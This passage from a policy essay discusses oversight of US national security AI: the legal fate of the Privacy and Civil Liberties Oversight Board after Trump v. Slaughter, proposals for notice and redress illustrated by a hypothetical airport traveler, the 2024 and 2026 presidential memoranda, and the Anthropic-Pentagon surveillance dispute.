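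The court of appeals suspended his order on July 1. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges found that the government had met the "stringent requirements" for a stay. They reasoned that the president can normally remove officials of this rank at will unless a statute clearly provides otherwise, and that the board's statute did not. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that the court later postponed argument until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

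On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that Congress cannot stop a president from firing FTC commissioners at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who exercise it. In the Court's view, the FTC exercises that power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them.

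PCLOB does none of these things, and the Court declined to define the outer limits of executive power. Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). But his examples, courts and the Federal Reserve, are not much like an advisory board.

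An AI oversight authority that could only make recommendations would therefore have a stronger case than a regulator for protecting its members from removal. That case would probably weaken if Congress let the authority order agencies to stop using AI systems. After *Slaughter*, the lack of binding power may be an advantage, though Patel and Toomey did not present it as one.

Congress would still have to write the protection into the statute, since its absence was the appeals court's main objection in the PCLOB case. Even then, a member who won in court might not get the job back, because the appeals court also held that forcing a president to work with officials he has removed interferes with his constitutional authority.

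The PCLOB appeal was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026) made the case for the fired members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, on the Brennan Center's website. A victory would no longer give the board the three members it needs for a quorum. Felten's term had expired in January 2025, and the law let him stay for at most one more year. LeBlanc could return, but he and Williams would be the only members.

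### What PCLOB still does

PCLOB has continued to publish. In early 2025, Williams described a policy for periods without a quorum. With her approval, the staff can issue reports and recommendations on projects that were already open. She can also use her own authority to have the agency request documents and interview officials.

The staff have used this latitude to publish reports. PCLOB's *Events and Press* page lists a 2026 report in which the staff conclude that Section 702 remains one of the country's most valuable tools against foreign threats, and that reforms since 2023 have helped privacy. Williams also published an op-ed urging Congress to renew the law. In a more critical report, the staff found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigor and clarity, and that the rankings do not meaningfully affect where the bureau puts its resources.

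So PCLOB is not defunct, since it can still criticize an agency. But one person now decides which staff reports to release, and no colleague from another party can vote against her or publish a dissent. The page's recent announcements include no report on AI in general, more than two years after PCLOB asked for comments on the subject.

Earlier presidents had also left the board unable to work, though they fired no one, and protecting members from removal would not have prevented this. During Barack Obama's presidency, the Federation of American Scientists complained that "for all practical purposes, there is no Board", because he had nominated too few members for a quorum. Departures caused another lapse in 2017.

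The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as one way for Congress to restrain agencies that it can no longer shield from the president. Such a rule may suit a regulator, because companies are left alone when the regulator can't act. But it gives the president an easy way to silence a watchdog by removing members. An AI oversight authority would do better with a rule that lets any remaining member, or the senior staff if no members remain, finish and publish reviews.

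### Deeks's alternative

Ashley Deeks, whose account of the "double black box" supports the argument about secrecy, would give Congress a larger role. In her summary in Just Security, she proposes a statute for high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action law. That law requires the president to approve each covert operation in writing and report it to the congressional intelligence committees. If Congress cannot agree on a full statute, Deeks wants it to at least require reports on the use of AI. She also suggests a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and an executive branch process for reviewing high-risk tools.

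Deeks develops the plan in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. Patel (2025) reviewed the book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* and agreed that reports to Congress would be better than the status quo, but she doubted that the covert action model fits. A covert operation is a distinct event that the president can approve and report, while an AI system supporting battlefield commanders may run all day and produce a constant stream of results. Congress would have to decide which results it wanted to hear about, and Patel questioned whether members and their staff could evaluate the information.

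Congress could avoid much of the first difficulty by requiring agencies to report when they approve a high-risk system or make a major change to it, instead of when the system produces a result. It could also require a further report after a serious failure. This would not solve the lack of expertise, and Deeks concedes that thin staffing and politics hamper congressional oversight. She also notes that both parties see AI as essential to competition with China, which gives Congress less reason to look for problems.

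Her plan has a clear advantage over the AI oversight authority because a president can't fire members of a congressional committee, and Congress can cut off a program's money. But a board can spend a year studying one system, which a committee is unlikely to do.

The two proposals are compatible, and Deeks also suggests an expert board that could follow PCLOB's example. Patel called this kind of oversight critical but warned that PCLOB would need a much larger mission and budget to cover national security AI. She wrote six months after the dismissals but did not discuss how to stop a president from dismissing such a board's members.

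Patel also recommended that Congress require minimum staffing for the oversight offices inside agencies and have their personnel answer directly to congressional committees. If Congress applied both rules to the AI oversight authority, the authority's staff could keep informing the committees even when the members' seats were empty. The administration might resist, but dismissing three people would not be enough to stop that reporting.

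## Notice, redress and the case for legislation

Even a well-staffed board would do little for most people an AI system harms, because it would study a program as a whole and could finish its review without hearing about a particular person's case. Toomey therefore asks for two further safeguards, notice and redress. Notice means telling people that an agency used an AI system in a decision that affected them. Redress means giving them a way to challenge the decision and get it corrected. People need both, because few will contest a decision they don't know about, and knowing about it is of limited use if they can't contest it.

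The OMB guidance of March 2024 required notice and redress for AI that affected people's rights. In his comment for Just Security that October, Toomey criticized the 2024 national security memorandum for requiring neither.

### A traveler's case

Airport searches are among the uses that worry Toomey, though he doesn't work through an example. Suppose a woman flies home to the United States four times in a year. Each time, officers take her aside, search her phone and question her for two hours. Software like the Automated Targeting System has flagged her because her itinerary resembles that of someone under investigation, but she doesn't know about the software. If she complains about the officers, their supervisor can truthfully reply that they followed procedure, and she will still be flagged on her fifth trip.

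Before any search, the agency could publish a general statement that it uses software to choose travelers for inspection. A traveler searched by mistake would then at least know what kind of error to suspect. An individual warning before her next flight would help her more, because she could explain her travel in time to avoid another search, but it would help a smuggler even more.

Notice after the search is easier to defend. Officials could write to a traveler to tell her that an automated system had contributed to her selection and explain how to request a review. She could then show that she had been visiting a sick parent, and an official could clear her. If the full reason is secret, the letter could still include a summary, for example that her route resembled a suspicious pattern, without identifying the investigation or the score that triggered the search.

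The correction also has to reach the software. If the model rescores a traveler before every flight, it may flag her again the day after an official clears her. The agency would need to record the clearance in a form the system uses, and ideally check whether the same pattern was wrongly flagging other people.

The government already does something similar for the No Fly List, which bars people from boarding planes. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a case the ACLU brought, a federal judge in Oregon ruled the list's redress process unconstitutional. When the government keeps citizens or permanent residents off a flight, it now tells them whether they are on the list and may give them an unclassified summary of the reasons. A federal appeals court upheld the revised process in 2019, although the government had withheld some of its reasons. This is good evidence that partial notice can work. But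 the process would not help the woman in the example, because officers search her and then let her travel.

Agencies can reasonably object that some of the people they notify will be real suspects, who could respond to a letter by destroying evidence or sending someone else on the next trip. If everyone the software flagged received a letter, a criminal group could also send its members across the border one by one and learn which of them the government had noticed by seeing who received a letter and who didn't.

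Toomey replies that the "content, timing, and exact mechanics" of notice and redress may depend on context, but that they "do not disappear entirely" in national security matters. This is convincing in the traveler's case. She already knows from four searches that the government is interested in her, so a letter would reveal little more than the use of software.

The reply is weaker for someone whose messages an AI tool has selected for secret monitoring. That person doesn't know anyone has made a decision, and notice would probably have to wait until the monitoring ended. An agency that controlled the delay could make it permanent. Toomey does not say who should control it, but one solution would be to make the agency ask a judge for each extension.

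### The 2024 memorandum and framework

Biden (2024) warned in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* that the country could lose ground to its competitors unless the government adopted AI with "responsible speed". He also told agencies to protect civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. Most of the specific rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Every federal use of AI was to fall under either this framework or the OMB guidance, so national security systems would now have rules of their own.

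The framework prohibited nine uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to track people based "solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights, to make the final decision on someone's immigration status, or to infer a person's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. They could not remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Several of the prohibitions were weaker than they looked. The ban on using AI to "unlawfully" suppress speech, for example, covered only suppression that was already illegal.

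A second list covered high-impact uses, which agencies could pursue if they took precautions. AI counted as high-impact when its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to rights, safety or national security. The framework presumed that several activities were high-impact, including classifying someone as a national security threat in a way that could affect their liberty or ability to enter the country. Software that flagged travelers as possible threats would probably have counted as high-impact.

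Before using such a system, an agency had to follow practices much like OMB's, starting with an impact assessment and realistic tests. The assessment was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The agency also had to guard against operators trusting the system too much. The framework required an independent evaluation only "to the extent practicable".

These practices could have helped the traveler indirectly, by exposing a badly designed pattern before the agency used it. None of them required the agency to tell her anything. The framework added procedural safeguards for federal employees and people with government job offers, but not for travelers or immigrants.

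According to Patel's comment in the Just Security roundup, an agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards, as under the OMB guidance. The officer had to report waivers to the national security adviser, and the total number had to be public. Civil liberties and privacy officials were to describe each waiver's scope and justification in their annual reports. That was more than the draft OMB guidance had offered, but the quality of the reports would depend on officials inside the agency that wanted the waiver.

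The framework gave agencies 180 days, until April 2025, to begin following the practices. By then Trump was three months into his second term. He left the memorandum formally in force until June 2026, but we don't know how closely agencies followed it.

### Responses to the 2024 memorandum

Toomey welcomed the memorandum's requirements to track AI systems better, assess them for risks and bias, and appoint chief AI officers, and he approved of some of its prohibitions. But he thought qualifications such as "solely" weakened the prohibitions. In his experience, DHS and the FBI easily got around limits of this kind by citing an additional purpose, however vague. He is right about the wording, since an analyst who tracked a protester because of her speeches and an anonymous tip would not be acting solely on her speeches.

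Toomey objected mainly that agencies would continue "policing themselves". Neither document mentioned PCLOB, and the few transparency measures left out much of what the government had learned from its surveillance scandals. He called the absence of notice and redress a "huge hole" that would leave people harmed by AI with little recourse.

Patel also criticized the word "solely" and the lack of external oversight. She cited her PCLOB essay with Toomey, so her comment restates their shared position and is not an outside endorsement. She did add that outsiders could not tell which programs came under the memorandum and which under the OMB guidance, so someone who suspected a violation would not know which rules to cite.

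Ashley Deeks and Brianna Rosen provide more independent support on oversight. Deeks praised the attention to legality and testing, and thought the agencies' new AI governance boards might be enough to make officials justify their decisions to one another. But she noted that agencies had to send reports to the president or the national security adviser but not to Congress. She suggested that the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, lead a joint review of high-impact operations.

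Rosen, a senior fellow at Just Security who had worked for the council, called the memorandum a "watershed moment" but worried about the waivers. If intelligence agencies both ran the waiver process and assessed their own performance, she wrote, "that's a problem". She noted the lack of a mandatory external oversight board.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House official, was more positive. He had co-written the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which made an exception for national security. Asked whether the memorandum placed meaningful limits on AI, he answered "kind of, maybe". He preferred the framework because it had a list of prohibited uses, resembled the OMB guidance and would be easier to update as technology changed, though that would also make it easier for officials to weaken.

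Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried that the limits might go too far. He warned that competitors, including China, would not respect American guardrails, and he wanted the government to keep checking that its lists did not unduly restrict useful AI. This is a serious argument for weapons and intelligence analysis, where a rival's faster system could matter in a war. It is a much weaker argument against notice, because sending a traveler a letter after a search doesn't slow down any military program.

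Toomey has considerable support in the roundup on outside oversight, but no other contributor took up individual notice or redress. Patel and Pugh both predicted that the policy might not survive a change of administration, and that prediction held up well.

### What changed in 2026

Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, which removed the framework too. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to adopt AI faster. He kept some general commitments but dropped most of the specific safeguards:

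| Subject | 2024 memorandum and framework | 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine specific uses | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | A definition and a list | No such category |
| Impact assessments | Required for high-impact uses | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Realistic tests, including checks for bias | Tests of security and performance, with standard methods due in October 2026 |
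| Responsibility | Clear human accountability and trained operators | Commanders and agency heads accountable; new training curriculum |
| Waivers | Could excuse a system from safeguards | Could excuse a contractor from termination |
| Notice and redress for the public | None | None |

The memorandum's most precise rules protect the government's control over its suppliers. Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An exception can last a year at most, and the agency's head must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. Agencies don't have to file a comparable report when they use AI to put someone on a watchlist.

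Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, defended the directive in his half of an article with Horowitz. He argued that the government now depends on AI it did not build and could not replicate, so it must secure access to the technology and the means to verify it. In his view, the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for testing methods and a test range to check those qualities.

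The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required" and steerability as the ability to make a system pursue given objectives. These properties guard against malfunctions, but they don't ensure that a system treats people fairly. A traveler-screening tool could meet both definitions while sending thousands of innocent people to secondary inspection, if its operators had decided to tolerate that many false alarms.

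Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change". He approved of keeping commanders responsible for how they use AI, which he said experts in both parties had long supported. He was less sure that anyone would trust this White House to carry out the policy, because it had acted as though executive power had no constraints.

EPIC was harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), complaining that agencies received little instruction on how to protect rights and no replacement for the framework. It also objected to the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the country, which matters for border and immigration programs. But the memorandum separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution, so the wording does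 not take away anyone's constitutional rights.

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing the memorandum with different earlier policies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compares it with Biden's memorandum and describes a decisive shift from governance first to adoption first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compares it with Trump's own 2025 policies and finds it more cautious, because it requires testing and bans unlawful surveillance. Both readings are fair, but the comparison with Biden's memorandum matters more for Toomey's argument. On that comparison, EPIC is right that agencies lost a detailed set of instructions.

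Trump gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the director of OMB 90 days to issue a policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. The policy was to match OMB's rules for other federal AI as closely as possible, "to the extent appropriate". As written, this instruction is close to what Patel and Toomey proposed in 2023, a common baseline with exceptions. The policy could also provide a form of redress, because OMB's 2025 guidance tells agencies to offer people affected by high-impact AI a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

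However, the qualification leaves the drafters a lot of discretion. The committee's main concern is cybersecurity, and the White House's other 2026 memorandum on these systems gives the director of the NSA a leading role in that work. The drafters will know a lot about protecting systems from attack but will have less reason to think about a traveler's appeal.

The policy was due on September 3, 2026, but there was still no public sign of it in early December. Trump did not require its publication, so the drafters may have issued it without announcing it. Either way, the public can't tell whether it provides for notice, who receives the reports, or whether anyone outside the agencies reviews them.

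### The appeal to Congress

Both presidents included a standard disclaimer that their rules created no legally enforceable rights. So even if Biden had included notice and redress, the traveler could not have used his framework to sue an agency that ignored them, and Trump could have removed them with one sentence. Congress can create rights that courts will enforce and a president can't rescind.

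On March 9, 2026, Toomey and Ashley Gorski, another ACLU lawyer, made a related argument to a wider audience in the Guardian. *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it* (Gorski and Toomey, 2026) presented a contract dispute as a fight over the future of American privacy. The AI company Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes" and declared the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was in federal court by September.

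The dispute supports the case for legislation because it was about what "lawful" allows. Bang and Gallagher reported in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that US agencies, including the Defense Department, have bought personal data such as browsing histories and locations from commercial brokers. No analyst could read millions of these records, but AI can combine them into profiles. A ban on unlawful surveillance, like the one in the 2026 memorandum, does not cover this practice if the purchases are legal.

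In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. He may well be right about the Pentagon's intentions. But he was also concerned about AI's ability to build profiles from scattered data, and a law would matter for agencies other than the Pentagon.

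People on several sides wanted Congress to set the limits. Advocacy groups wrote to congressional leaders that Americans should not have to depend on a private company to defend their constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). The digital rights group EFF made the same point and quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying, "I actually do believe it is Congress's job." Nguyen defended the 2026 memorandum but also wanted Congress to write the memorandum's ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into the annual defense and intelligence bills.

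Jeramie Scott of EPIC, in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (2026), asked Congress to close two gaps before renewing Section 702. One lets agencies buy Americans' data without a warrant. The other lets them use Americans' messages that they collect "incidentally" while targeting foreigners. These are EPIC's demands and should not be attributed to Gorski and Toomey.

In April 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The bill died in the Senate, and two years later Scott was still asking Congress to close the gap. Even if it had become law, it would have restricted only the data that agencies can feed into their systems. The traveler would need a different law, requiring the agency to tell her about the flag and let her challenge it.
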